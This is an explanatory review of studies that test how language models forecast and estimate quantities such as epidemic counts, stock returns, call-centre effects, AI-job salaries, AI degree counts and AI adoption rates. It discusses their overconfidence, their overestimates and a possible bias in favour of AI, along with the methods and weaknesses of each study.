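More capable models could still get worse scores because their errors varied so much in size. Suppose a measles outbreak produces 1,000 cases. A 90% quantile of 500 is too low and receives a penalty of 450 points, while a quantile of one million receives 99,900, more than 200 times as much. Compounding trends can easily produce overshoots of that size, since growth of 10% a day multiplies a number by about 490 million in 210 days. Five models had average measles errors of more than 100,000 cases 20 weeks ahead. A logarithmic scale, like the one in QuantSightBench, would give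 such errors much less weight.

The forecast ranges for treasuries in the game were more clearly too high. Lee and colleagues report that about half of the treasury outcomes at the longest horizons fell below the 10% quantile, when only a tenth should have. In 91% of the games, the treasury had fallen more than 40% from its peak.

### Why yes-or-no questions hide the overshoots

Many forecasting benchmarks contain only questions about whether a quantity will pass some threshold. They usually grade answers with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no).

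Two models might each give a 40% chance that annual sales of some AI chip will exceed $100 billion. If sales turn out to be $80 billion, both get a Brier score of 0.16, however much their other quantiles differ. But if one model's 90% quantile is $150 billion and the other's is $5 trillion, their pinball losses at that quantile are $7 billion and $492 billion.

Merrill and colleagues found this effect in their own results. They turned the quantile forecasts for the four collapsible quantities in the game into probabilities of exceeding a threshold. More capable models did better on these probabilities (a correlation of +0.50) but worse when the same forecasts were scored with the CRPS (−0.51). For measles, more capable models did better at all nine thresholds the researchers tried.

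The two scores suit different decisions. On this evidence, a manager who only needs to know whether AI adoption will pass 25% would do better with a more capable model, but a manager who sets a budget in proportion to the 90% quantile could lose a lot of money by using one.

### Model size and post-training

The most capable models are also newer, usually larger, and trained differently, so a correlation can't show which of these differences matters. Merrill and colleagues therefore compared the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 at two sizes, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

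Each version received the first 60 values of 100 artificial epidemics and 100 straight-line series that didn't crash, and continued each list ten times. The researchers calculated the CRPS from the spread of the ten continuations. The errors 210 steps ahead were as follows, with the trimmed means leaving out the most extreme series:

| Llama 3.1 version | Epidemics, median | Epidemics, trimmed mean | Straight lines, trimmed mean |
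|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, base | 190 | 3,100 | 6.04 |
| 70B, post-trained | 230 | 1.1 million | 7.25 |
| 405B, base | 680 | 67,000 | 5.77 |
| 405B, post-trained | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10^16 | 5.77 |

Larger model size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and the two together made them worse still. Post-training increased the error at least tenfold on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. Post-training had little or no effect on the straight-line series. At 16 steps ahead, the four versions had similar errors on the epidemics.

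In its largest errors, the model forecast far more daily infections than there are people on Earth. Nothing in the prompt indicated that the numbers counted people or implied any other limit.

The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence about post-training. Meta's post-training includes several kinds of training, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The post-trained models also had to continue a bare list of numbers with no instructions, which isn't how people normally use an assistant. A later section covers other evidence on how post-training affects confidence.

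### Stock returns

Share prices test a different kind of extrapolation, because the stocks that did best last week don't reliably do best again. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o twelve weeks of returns for ten unnamed stocks and asked it to rank them for the following week. They repeated this for 1,283 contests that human forecasters had entered on the website Forcerank.

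GPT-4o's rankings depended heavily on the latest week. In one analysis, the stocks' past rankings accounted for 84% of the variation in its forecasts. On a measure that combines the response to past returns with the extra weight on recent ones, GPT-4o scored 38 and the human forecasters 12. Actual returns tended to reverse slightly, so stocks the model ranked highly did a little worse on average. The pattern was the same in simulated contests covering dates after the model's training data ended.

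GPT-4o's forecasts also depended little on whether past trends had persisted. Chen and colleagues generated series of artificial market returns, ranging from those in which a rise usually led to a fall to those in which it usually led to another rise. GPT-4o put nearly the same weight on the latest return in all of them. With real returns, adding a summary of research on this mistake to the prompt reduced that weight by roughly 30%. Models from Anthropic and Google extrapolated similarly.

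In a separate test, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to ten years of monthly returns for a stock and asked for an expected return and an 80% interval for the next month. Across 485 usable forecasts, the expected return averaged 2.0%, compared with 1.38% for the past returns in the prompts and 1.12% for the returns that followed. Because monthly returns vary so much, the gap between forecasts and outcomes was not statistically significant in this sample, but it was significant in an earlier run with 10,000 prompts.

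GPT-4o's 80% intervals contained 69.3% of the outcomes. Intervals between the 10% and 90% quantiles of the past returns would have contained 78.0%. GPT-4o's intervals were narrower, with an average width of 21.1 percentage points compared with 24.8.

More outcomes were above the interval (19.3%) than below it (11.4%), even though the forecasts were too optimistic on average. Stocks occasionally make very large gains, and GPT-4o set the upper end too low to allow for them. Lowering the forecasts to remove the optimism would have put even more outcomes above the interval, unless the upper end was also moved further from the centre.

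The optimism also depended on the format of the data. GPT-4o's forecasts were above the historical average when Chen and colleagues gave it a chart of a stock's returns, but below the average when they gave it a chart of the same stock's prices.

### A simulated call centre

AI adoption depends partly on how much firms gain from the technology. In *RehearsalBench*, Siddiqui and Perera (2026) tested whether language models can forecast the effects of changes inside a company. They built a simulator of bank call centres from historical call records and used it to create 14 fictional banks. Ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, read each bank's management reports and forecast the effects of changes such as cutting staff, offering to call customers back, and introducing an AI voice agent that handles some calls itself.

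For each change, the models gave a best estimate and an 80% interval for each of five outcomes, such as waiting time and staff cost. The simulator can run the same calls with and without the change, so Siddiqui and Perera could calculate the effect directly, which a real company can't do.

On average, every model forecast the direction of every effect correctly. The nine models with enough complete runs to be ranked scored 53–77% better than a forecast of no effect. But all the models overstated the size of the same three effects:

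| Change | Effect | Range of models' average forecasts | Simulated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistance for staff | Shorter calls | 9.0–12.6 seconds | 8.6 seconds |
| Callbacks | Shorter waits | 1.1–5.4 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| AI voice agent | More customers calling again | 0.46–0.58 percentage points | 0.10 percentage points |

Overconfidence was much less common than these overestimates. The leading forecasters' 80% intervals contained 80–100% of the simulated effects, so they were about right or slightly too wide. The intervals from Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash often contained only 11–50%.

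One possible cause is the sales material in the prompts. Each bank's documents included a note in which a voice-agent vendor claimed that calls passed on to staff would be 30% shorter. Models could also request vendors' reference figures, which exaggerated the true effects up to about sixfold. Siddiqui and Perera haven't tested this explanation by removing the material. The explanation fits the benefits of AI assistance and callbacks better than the increase in repeat calls, which a vendor has no reason to exaggerate.

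The call records date from 1999 to 2003, so Siddiqui and Perera based the simulated effects of AI tools on published ranges where these existed and on their own assumptions elsewhere. If a real voice agent generated more repeat calls than the simulated one, the models' forecasts would be closer to the truth.

The researchers also had twelve models forecast the outcomes of 33 changes at real organisations, using disguised descriptions. Sixteen involved open-source software teams adopting AI coding tools, and most of the others involved government call centres or workplace experiments. They excluded cases where a model seemed to know the outcome already. Models that forecast well in the simulation also tended to forecast well on the real cases, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

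That agreement partly reflects how well each model estimated its own uncertainty, since coverage in the simulation was correlated with coverage on the real changes (0.78). The evidence for differences between models on the real changes was also weak. Because the comparison concerns rankings, it doesn't show that models overstate the effects of real AI tools.

### From these tests to AI adoption

Anyone forecasting AI adoption from a few years of growth faces the same uncertainty as in the invented example about where growth will level off. A narrow range based on a single curve would therefore be overconfident even if the curve fitted perfectly. Spending on data centres and sales of AI chips also resemble the artificial epidemics, because no obvious upper limit prevents an extrapolation from reaching absurd values.

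An adoption rate can't exceed 100%. If 32% of firms end up using AI, a forecast can be at most 68 percentage points too high, so the enormous overshoots that dominated the epidemic scores can't occur. Labelling the numbers as percentages also gives a model a reason to forecast slower growth near the limit, which the models given unlabelled numbers lacked.

Epidemics also rise and then fall, whereas adoption of a technology that firms find useful is more likely to level off. In the invented example, a forecast of continued doubling would be about 48 points too high in year 4 if the ceiling were 40%, and the error would be larger if firms abandoned the technology. Stock returns resemble adoption even less. A good week for a stock is little help in predicting the next one, but most firms that use AI this year will probably use it next year, so some extrapolation of adoption is reasonable.

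None of these experiments shows whether the subject of AI changes a forecast. Researchers could test that by giving models the same early figures under two labels, such as AI adoption and contactless payments. They would need to include some series that kept growing, some that levelled off and some that fell, so that extrapolating wouldn't always be an error. Data on actual AI uptake, covered in a later section, can show whether forecasts were too high, but not how much of the error came from the AI label and how much from the early growth.

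RehearsalBench is the closest of these tests to forecasting AI, but it tests forecasts of what a tool does inside one organisation, not how many organisations will adopt it. It also gives little evidence that models are biased in favour of AI. Callbacks don't involve AI, and repeat calls are a drawback of the voice agent, so only the overestimate for AI assistance, which ranged from 5% to 47%, made AI look better than it was in the simulation.

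## Audits of estimates about AI jobs and degrees

A language model's forecast of AI adoption can be too high because the model extrapolated early growth, as it might for any quantity, or because it overrates AI in particular. To separate these causes, researchers can ask the model about AI and about something closely comparable, then check both answers against records. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) did this for salaries and degrees in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*. They tested 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Meta's Llama 3.3, and also examined how often the models recommend AI to people who ask for advice.

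The first version of the paper, from January 2026, used different experiments and covered up to 17 models, most of them older. It had no test on degrees. It measured how closely 12 open-weight models' internal representations linked each of 14 academic fields to phrases such as "The leading academic discipline". AI had the strongest average link to these phrases, but it also had the strongest link to neutral phrases and to insults such as "The most pathetic academic field". This suggests that AI is prominent in the models' representations, but doesn't show that the association is favourable. The results below come from the current version unless stated otherwise.

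### Recommendations

The models wrote top-five lists in reply to questions about investments, fields of study, careers and startups. AI appeared in 75.18% of the lists, with a mean rank of 1.23. It therefore came first in at least 77% of the lists that included it, or about 58% of all the lists.

Trabelsi and colleagues call this prominence rather than bias. There is no official record of the five best fields to study, so no one can mark a list as wrong, and AI may deserve a high place on many such lists. The January version had gone further by contrasting the commercial models, which recommended AI in 70% of investment answers, with the more cautious views of experts such as the International Monetary Fund. But experts can also be wrong about investments, and a warning that AI shares are risky doesn't rule out AI as one of five promising themes.

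The wording of the questions may also favour AI. The January version lists 100 questions, which are 20 requests each worded five ways. They ask for the "top", "best", "leading", "strongest" or "most promising" options, usually with a phrase such as "right now". Asking for the most promising startup sectors right now is close to asking which sectors are fashionable.

Trying five near-synonyms is a weak check on this, because the situation behind the question stays the same. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) gave four models 4,442 opinion prompts and looked for cases where a model kept choosing the same answer although many others were plausible. Only about a quarter of these strong preferences persisted when the researchers put the question in a different scenario. The study covered opinions in general, so it doesn't show whether a preference for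 AI would persist.

Trabelsi and colleagues also cite *Where do LLMs learn to recommend AI?*, a manuscript on how superlatives such as "best" and "top" affect recommendations of AI. They list it as anonymous and under review. Because it is unpublished, other researchers can't yet check the size of the effect or the method.

### Salaries in visa applications

Salary estimates can be tested more firmly because they can be checked against records. US employers hiring a foreign specialist on an H-1B visa must file an application describing the job, and the government publishes data from these applications. Trabelsi and colleagues used 2,004 records from fiscal years 2023 to 2025.

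The researchers compared AI jobs with closely matched non-AI jobs because AI jobs may be concentrated in expensive cities and well-paid occupations, which would make a comparison with all other jobs misleading. In the January version, the jobs in each matched group had the same occupation code, state, industry code and full-time status, and half of them were AI jobs. A machine learning engineer and a software engineer could be in the same group if their employers had filed both jobs under the code for software developers.

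A Qwen language model sorted the job titles into AI and non-AI, and the researchers excluded titles it labeled ambiguous. They showed 200 of the remaining titles to a human expert without the model's labels. The expert's answers matched 91 of the 100 AI labels and 99 of the 100 non-AI labels. Mistakes at that rate would probably make the measured difference between the groups slightly too small.

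The prompt described each job and asked for its yearly salary. On average, the models' estimates were 11.03% above the recorded wage for AI jobs and 3.51% above it for the matched jobs. Dividing 1.1103 by 1.0351 gives 1.073, so the models overestimated salaries for AI jobs by about 7% relative to the matched jobs.

The researchers then tested whether the title alone could cause the difference. They replaced the title of each non-AI job with that of its matched AI job and left the rest of the prompt, including the occupation code and location, unchanged. For example, "software engineer" might become "machine learning engineer". The models' salary estimates rose by 10.17%. A much smaller increase would have been reasonable, because the recorded wages of the AI jobs were 2.66% higher than those of the matched non-AI jobs.

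If the models overestimate AI jobs by 7.3% relative to the others, and recorded wages for AI jobs are 2.66% higher, the models' estimates for them should be about 10.1% higher. Swapping the title produced almost exactly that difference, so the title seems to account for nearly all of it.

The swap is good evidence of a causal effect, since nothing else in the prompt changed. It is weaker evidence that AI is a special case, because other specialised titles, such as "cloud security engineer", might raise the estimates as much. Swapping in one of those titles would be a useful control.

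### The wage behind the salary comparison

The recorded wage in this comparison is the prevailing wage, a minimum that can differ from what the employer pays. The Department of Labor's *Improving Wage Protections for the Temporary and Permanent Employment* (2026) explains that an employer must offer at least the prevailing wage or the wage it pays to similar workers, whichever is higher. The department calculates the prevailing wage from survey data for the occupation and area, at one of four levels that reflect experience, education and supervision, and doesn't use the job title.

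The four levels are at the 17th, 34th, 50th and 67th percentiles of local wages in the occupation, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *DOL Proposes Rule to Increase Wage Levels for H-1B Visa*. These percentiles have been the same since 2005 (Penn Wharton Budget Model, *The Impact of Higher Prevailing Wages on the H-1B Visa Lottery*, 2026), so they applied throughout the study period. In fiscal year 2024, 63% of the certified applications were at the two lowest levels, so the prevailing wage for most of these jobs was well below the middle of the local range.

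In the averages from the SBA Office of Advocacy, the second-level prevailing wage is $98,987, while the 52nd percentile is $123,212, about 24% higher. If a second-level job paid the higher figure and a model estimated it exactly, the estimate would be counted as 24% too high. The average overestimates of 11.03% and 3.51% may therefore not be overestimates of actual pay, and the models' estimates could even have been too low for both groups.

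The comparison between AI and non-AI jobs is meant to deal with this problem. The January version argues that the matched jobs provide a baseline, so only the additional overestimate for AI jobs counts as bias. That works if actual pay exceeds the prevailing wage by the same percentage in both groups. But if AI jobs paid 11% more than the prevailing wage and the matched jobs paid 3.5% more, the models' estimates would be right on average for both groups, and the apparent bias would disappear.

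Such a difference is plausible. If a machine learning engineer and a software engineer have the same occupation code, area and level, the survey gives them the same prevailing wage, even if the employer pays extra for AI skills. The observed premium of 2.66% may therefore understate how much more AI jobs pay, because where matched jobs have the same occupation code, it would mostly reflect differences in location and level. In the title swap, an AI title raises the estimate by about 10%, but this benchmark can't measure how much of that rise is a mistake.

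Some very well-paid jobs have wages too high for the survey to estimate, so the Department of Labor issues a prevailing wage of $115 an hour, or $239,200 a year. This ceiling probably affects few of the records, because the average prevailing wages at the two lowest levels are less than half that amount.

The same data include a better benchmark, the offered wage, which is what the employer proposes to pay. The Department of Labor's *H 1B FY19 Record Layout*, which describes the 2019 file, lists it separately from the prevailing wage. Trabelsi and colleagues used the offered-wage fields to filter their records but compared the models' estimates with the prevailing wage. Repeating the comparison with the offered wage would show how much of the 7% difference remains. Bonuses and shares could still cause some mismatch if the models learned from pay figures that included them.

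### Degrees and other credentials

The second numerical test uses counts of degrees and other credentials, which avoids the problem of a legal minimum. Each item is the number that one programme awarded in one year. The sample covers 2022 to 2024 and contains 304 items for AI and 304 for other computing subjects, including computer science, information technology and computer security.

The models didn't see the name of the institution or the number awarded that year. The 11 models made 6,688 predictions, one for each programme-year, and all were usable.

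New programmes tend to have few graduates, so the researchers matched AI and non-AI programmes on whether they had a record for the previous year and on roughly how many awards it showed. They also adjusted for the exact number of awards.

To measure the errors, they used a zero-adjusted log ratio. Like the logarithmic interval score in QuantSightBench, it depends on ratios instead of differences, so large programmes don't dominate the result. Doubling the true figure and halving it count as equal errors in opposite directions. The zero adjustment is needed because some programmes may award nothing in a given year, and no one can divide by zero. The usual adjustment adds one to both numbers:

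error = log((estimate + 1) / (actual count + 1))

The researchers averaged the 11 models' errors for each programme-year and then calculated the average difference, d, between AI and non-AI programmes within the matched groups. With natural logarithms, e^d − 1 converts d back into a percentage.

The relative overestimation for AI programmes was 28.47% (95% confidence interval 12.80% to 46.32%). This figure compares the models' estimates for AI programmes with their estimates for other programmes, relative to the actual numbers, so it does not mean that their figures for AI degrees were 28% too high. For example, if an AI programme and a computer science programme each award nine degrees, and a model estimates eight for AI and six for computer science, the adjusted ratios are 9/10 and 7/10. The relative overestimation is then about 29%, although both estimates are too low.

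The researchers repeated the analysis on narrower sets of programmes:

| Comparison | Programme-years | Relative overestimation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 608 | 28.47% | 12.80 to 46.32% |
| Programmes with a record for the previous year | 462 | 14.57% | 0.28 to 30.89% |
| AI and non-AI programmes at the same institution | 116 | 32.56% | 0.22 to 75.34% |
| AI and general computing subjects | 270 | 36.99% | 13.74 to 65.00% |
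| AI and computer science only | 84 | 38.94% | 5.34 to 83.25% |
| 2022 only | 146 | 17.65% | −10.03 to 53.85% |
| 2023 only | 194 | 7.69% | −11.36 to 30.83% |
| 2024 only | 268 | 54.49% | 26.60 to 88.53% |

Using more similar subjects didn't reduce the effect, which counts against the idea that AI programmes merely differ from computing programmes in general. The estimate for programmes at the same institution is similar to the main one, but very uncertain because more than four fifths of the sample dropped out.

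The effect was about half as large among programmes with a record for the previous year, and its confidence interval barely excludes zero. Trabelsi and colleagues accept that the programmes' age contributes to the main result. Rough arithmetic puts the relative overestimation for the other 146 programme-years at around 85%. The models seem to have overestimated AI most where they had the least history to go on, and forecasters of a new AI market also have little history to use.

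Small counts can strongly affect this measure. If the adjustment adds one to both the estimate and the actual count, an estimate of five degrees for a programme that awarded none gives a ratio of 6, the same as an estimate of 59 for a programme that awarded nine. A few AI programmes with no graduates yet could therefore raise the average noticeably.

The official categories may also miss some people with AI degrees. For example, a university might record a graduate who specialised in AI as a computer science graduate. If a model's estimate included such graduates, it would cover a broader group than the official count, and the difference would appear as an overestimate in the comparison.

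The effect varied widely among the 11 models. It was 91.73% for Claude Sonnet 5, 73.54% for Mistral Medium 3.5 and 54.51% for Llama 3.3, but 11.85% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 7.40% for Qwen3.6-27B, the lowest. Six of the individual confidence intervals excluded zero. Without Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Medium 3.5, the overall figure fell to 18.84%, with an interval from 4.44% to 35.23%.

### Agreement among the models

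All 11 models had a positive estimate in the degree test. The chance of this would be 1 in 2,048 if each model were equally likely to err in either direction, independently of the others. But language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors may not be independent. The researchers also compared all the models with the same 608 programme-years, so if the AI programmes in the sample happened to have unusually few graduates, every model would tend to look biased in favour of AI.

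Trabelsi and colleagues recognise this and don't treat the agreement as a statistical test. They also average the models' errors before the main analysis, so that 11 answers about one programme don't count as 11 separate pieces of evidence. Removing any single model left the overall figure between 23.43% and 30.79%, so no one model is responsible for the result, though the models could still share an error.

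### Directional bias without a range

The models gave single numbers, and the prompt for the degree test told them not to give ranges. The results are therefore evidence of bias in favour of AI, but they don't show whether the models were overconfident.

All the salaries and degree counts are also from past years, so some of them may have been in a model's training data, and estimating them didn't require predicting growth. An error about the past can still affect a forecast. If a manager asks what AI engineers will earn next year and the model starts from a figure that is 7% too high, the forecast will be 7% too high even if the model gets the growth right. The error could be much larger if the model also overestimates growth, which this study doesn't test.

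The degree results may arise because models trained in 2025 or 2026 project AI's recent popularity back onto earlier years. If so, the overestimates should be largest for 2022, but the largest was for 2024. Trabelsi and colleagues point out that the yearly figures are too uncertain to establish a trend in either direction.

The January version describes a feedback loop in which job candidates ask for higher salaries because a model told them that AI jobs pay well, and employers raise their offers to match. An inflated salary forecast could then partly come true, which would make the bias harder to detect from later salaries.

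### Proposed origins

Trabelsi and colleagues suggest four possible sources of the bias, none of which they test:

- **Training text.** Models learn from large amounts of writing about AI, and much of it may be enthusiastic.
- **Assistant identity.** Developers train models to answer as AI assistants, which might make the models' answers about AI more favourable.
- **Preference training.** In this part of post-training, developers reward the kinds of answers that people rate highly, and those people may like answers that recommend AI.
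- **Recycled model output.** Text written by earlier models can end up in the training data of later ones, which could pass on the bias or strengthen it.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If training text is the main cause, the bias should already be present in a base model. If preference training is the main cause, the bias should grow during post-training. If the bias depends on the assistant's identity, it should change when the model answers as someone else. If recycled model output contributes, the bias should be stronger in later models trained on more of that output. A later section covers tests of such explanations.

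The January version found a larger bias in commercial models than in open-weight ones and suggested that preference training might have taught the commercial models to treat AI as a "safe, modern, high-value" default. That difference is weak evidence for the explanation, because developers often use preference training on open-weight models too. The degree results also show no clear divide between commercial and open-weight models. The effect was between 8% and 14% for the models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, but 55% for the open-weight Llama 3.3 and 92% for Claude Sonnet 5.

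## Estimates and forecasts of AI adoption

A forecast of AI adoption is harder to check than a salary estimate because surveys measure adoption in several ways. Published rates for American businesses in 2026 ranged from 17% to 86%, depending on which businesses the researchers asked and what counted as using AI. A model's figure can be too high by one measure and about right by another.

### What the surveys count

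*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) describes the Business Trends and Outlook Survey as the best source for the share of US firms using AI. The US Census Bureau sends the survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and about 20,000 replied to each round in late 2025. With that many replies, random sampling error in the national rate is probably less than one percentage point.

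In September 2023 the Bureau began asking businesses whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services", and 3.7% said yes. Society Speaks' *AI and Employment* (2026) reports that the figure had reached about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use "in any of its business functions" instead, and the rate jumped to 17.3%. Dror Poleg, who charts the answers to the two questions separately, attributes the jump to the new definition. Allen finds that the jump was 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing, so no single factor converts old figures into new ones.

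The rate has kept rising under the new question. It was 17–20% between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and 22% at the end of July, according to Tran's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). The latest figure, from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, is 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October.

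Other measures cover different groups or kinds of use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, weights firms by number of employees, and a chart in Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026) separates firms by size. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Bick and colleagues of how many workers use AI. Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* cites a McKinsey survey about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers people who had completed a Goldman Sachs business programme.

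| What the figure measures | Date | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI in any business function | Sept–Oct 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| The same, weighted by employees | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) |
| US firms with at least 250 employees | Oct 2026 | 40.7% | Willison |
| US workers using generative AI at work | Nov 2025 | 41% | Allen |
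| US workers using generative AI at work | Early 2026 | 43% | Henseke and colleagues |
| Respondents at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue that are scaling AI agents | 2026 | 40% | Fullstory |
| Firms in four countries, according to executives | Published 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| US workers whose firm uses AI, according to executives | Nov 2025 | 78% | Allen |
| US small businesses run by graduates of one programme | Aug 2026 | 86% | The Tribune |

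Firm size accounts for much of the difference between AI adoption rates in surveys of firms and surveys of workers. Allen reports that firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but employ 27% of workers, while firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers. An average that counts every firm equally therefore mostly reflects small businesses, which use AI less, while a survey of workers includes many people at large firms.

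Estimates of adoption also depend on how use is defined. In the November 2025 survey of workers, 41% used generative AI at work at all, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. Based on executives' answers, an estimated 78% of workers were at firms using some form of AI, compared with 54% at firms using large language models. A firm counts as an adopter even if most of its staff never use the technology.

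The old Census question produced much lower figures even after weighting by employees. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated a weighted rate of 11% from it in November 2025, about a third of the 32% that the new question gave soon afterwards. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* argues that the old wording confused software companies and left out internal work such as finance and customer service. Ramp's spending data put adoption at 46.6%, but the businesses in that data may not be typical of all US firms.

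### Interpreting an answer of 40%

Suppose the manager asks in October 2026 what share of US firms use AI, and a model answers 40%, with a 90% interval of 35–45%. The estimate is about 15 percentage points above the Census rate of 24.6%, and the interval score against that rate is 218. The estimate is three points below the 43% of workers who used generative AI in early 2026, and the interval score against that figure is 10, the width of the interval. The answer also fits the rate of AI use among large firms, or the share of large organisations that are scaling AI agents.

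A tester can distinguish between these possibilities by repeating the question with the Bureau's exact wording, the population and the two-week period. If the answer drops to about 25%, the first answer was probably an estimate of a different quantity. If it stays at 40%, the model is overestimating the Census rate, although its answer may still be based on figures for workers or large firms.

The tester can also ask for adoption rates among all firms, workers and large firms. A model that gives 40%, 65% and 70% respectively overestimates all three, while a model that gives 40% for each doesn't seem to distinguish between them.

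The Census rate rose by 7.3 points in about eleven months. If it kept rising at that speed, it would reach 40% in the second half of 2028, so 40% could be a reasonable forecast for that year.

A mismatch can also make a forecast look too low. Suppose a model's training text ends in September 2025, when the Census rate was just under 10%, and the model forecasts 13% for the following October. The forecast would look almost 12 points too low, but much of the gap would come from the new question, which the training text didn't cover.

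### Forecasts of job postings and AI occupations

*How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (Osborn, Valecha and colleagues, 2025) tests forecasts of changes in the demand for workers, a possible consequence of AI adoption. Its first dataset is an index of job advertisements on the website Indeed, which compares seasonally adjusted postings in each of 55 US sectors with their level on 1 February 2020. The index covers the whole economy, including nursing and construction, so AI is only one of many influences on it.

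The second dataset contains yearly figures for AI-related occupations, such as machine learning specialists and robotics engineers, in ten sectors. The figures come from the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, which draws on a survey of more than 1,000 employers.

Osborn and colleagues describe the Forum's figures as projected changes, so a model is scored on how closely it matches a projection. If those figures exaggerate the growth of AI jobs, a model that exaggerates it by the same amount has no measured error.

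In each test, a model received the earlier values and forecast the later ones:

| Test | Values supplied | Values to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Job postings, yearly | 2020–2023 | 2024–2025 |
| Job postings, quarterly | 2020–2023 | 2024–2025 |
| AI occupations, short | 2016–2022 | 2023–2024 |
| AI occupations, long | 2016–2019 | 2020–2024 |

The three models were GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1, with knowledge cutoffs in October and December 2023. All the job-postings outcomes came after those cutoffs. Most of the outcomes in the long test of AI occupations came before them, and the models' errors were smaller in that test than in the short one. Osborn and colleagues attribute this to leakage of outcomes into the training data. The postings data end on 10 October 2025, so the final quarter covers only ten days.

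The researchers used three kinds of prompt. In the direct prompt, they asked the model to continue the series. In the event prompt, they asked it to list relevant events, such as the spread of cloud computing, before continuing the series. In the multiplier prompt, they also asked for events, but then for a growth factor for each period, such as 1.05 for 5% growth.

The next table gives the average squared errors for the direct prompt. The comparison forecast is a moving average, which repeats the mean of the three most recent values.

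| Forecaster | Postings, yearly | Postings, quarterly | AI occupations, short | AI occupations, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average | 1,525 | 526 | 2,572 | 1,537 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 821 | 1,206 | 1,881 | 838 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 860 | 1,667 | 1,800 | 850 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,453 | 651,229 | 4,700 | 2,117 |

The figure of 651,229 is probably a misprint. The averages in the persona results below match the other figures only if the true value is 3,306, the value the paper prints for the 70B model with the multiplier prompt.

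For quarterly postings, the moving average beat every model with every prompt. Judging by its squared error, it typically missed by about 23 index points, compared with 35 for GPT-4o-mini. It did worse on the yearly series, probably because data from the last three years are more out of date than data from the last three quarters.

Listing events first gave a lower average error than the direct prompt in only five of the twelve combinations of model and test. The multiplier prompt sometimes failed completely, with an average squared error of about 2 × 10^29 for GPT-4o-mini's quarterly forecasts. A formatting mistake could be the cause, since a model that writes 105 instead of 1.05 for all eight quarters multiplies the index by about 10^16. The resulting forecast would look absurdly optimistic about jobs, but it would not be evidence of the model's actual growth estimate.

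### Seven professional personas

Osborn and colleagues also told the models to answer as one of seven professionals. These are the average squared errors across the three models, using the direct prompt:

| Persona | Postings, yearly | Postings, quarterly | AI occupations, short | AI occupations, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified researcher | 1,280 | 1,335 | 1,496 | 692 |
| HR manager | 951 | 1,579 | 2,295 | 1,033 |
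| Industry researcher | 1,272 | 1,991 | 1,877 | 858 |
| AI specialist | 1,636 | 2,253 | 1,686 | 762 |
| AI researcher | 1,602 | 2,797 | 1,922 | 878 |
| Economics researcher | 1,435 | 2,040 | 2,293 | 1,044 |
| Policy researcher | 1,470 | 2,422 | 7,987 | 3,615 |

The unified researcher persona is a senior analyst who combines historical, economic and industry evidence. Adding it to any of the other six personas lowered their average error on quarterly postings, but no combination was more accurate than the unified researcher alone.

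Osborn and colleagues conclude that the HR manager and unified researcher were the most accurate across all the datasets and that the AI specialist consistently did badly. Their figures only partly support this. On AI occupations, the AI specialist came second in both tests, while the HR manager came sixth in the short test and fifth in the long one.

The persona prompts also contain forecasting advice. The HR manager is told to "cap implausible year-over-year spikes", and the economics researcher to "dampen extremes and smooth trajectories". Either instruction could change a forecast even without a job title. The published comparison has no run without a persona and none with the advice alone, so it can't separate the effect of the identity from that of the advice.

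These results don't show whether the models were too optimistic about jobs, because squaring an error removes its sign. A forecast 20 points too high and one 20 points too low both count as 400. The results also don't test overconfidence, because the models gave only point forecasts. Publishing the average signed error for each persona would show whether answering as an AI specialist raises the forecasts.

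### Ratings of exposure to AI

Estimates of how many jobs AI could affect are a different quantity from adoption, and they vary greatly from one model to another. Henseke and colleagues asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Zhipu AI how much generative AI could help with British jobs. They combined 44 tasks with 25 occupational groups, giving 1,100 cases such as writing long documents in a particular group of jobs. For each case, the model divided 100% probability among four possibilities:

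- AI would not cut the time for the task by at least 25%.
- A chatbot alone would cut it by that much.
- AI would do so only when connected to other tools.
- AI would do so through its ability to process images.

The exposure score is the probability of the second possibility plus half the combined probability of the last two. Henseke and colleagues averaged the scores over the tasks in each job, giving more weight to tasks that workers rated important in a national survey.

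The share of jobs with a score above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending only on the model. The average scores varied much less, from 0.29 to 0.46. A fixed threshold can turn a moderate difference in scores into a large difference in the number of jobs above it. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, 34% of jobs would score above 0.5 with an average of 0.46, and 2% would with an average of 0.29.

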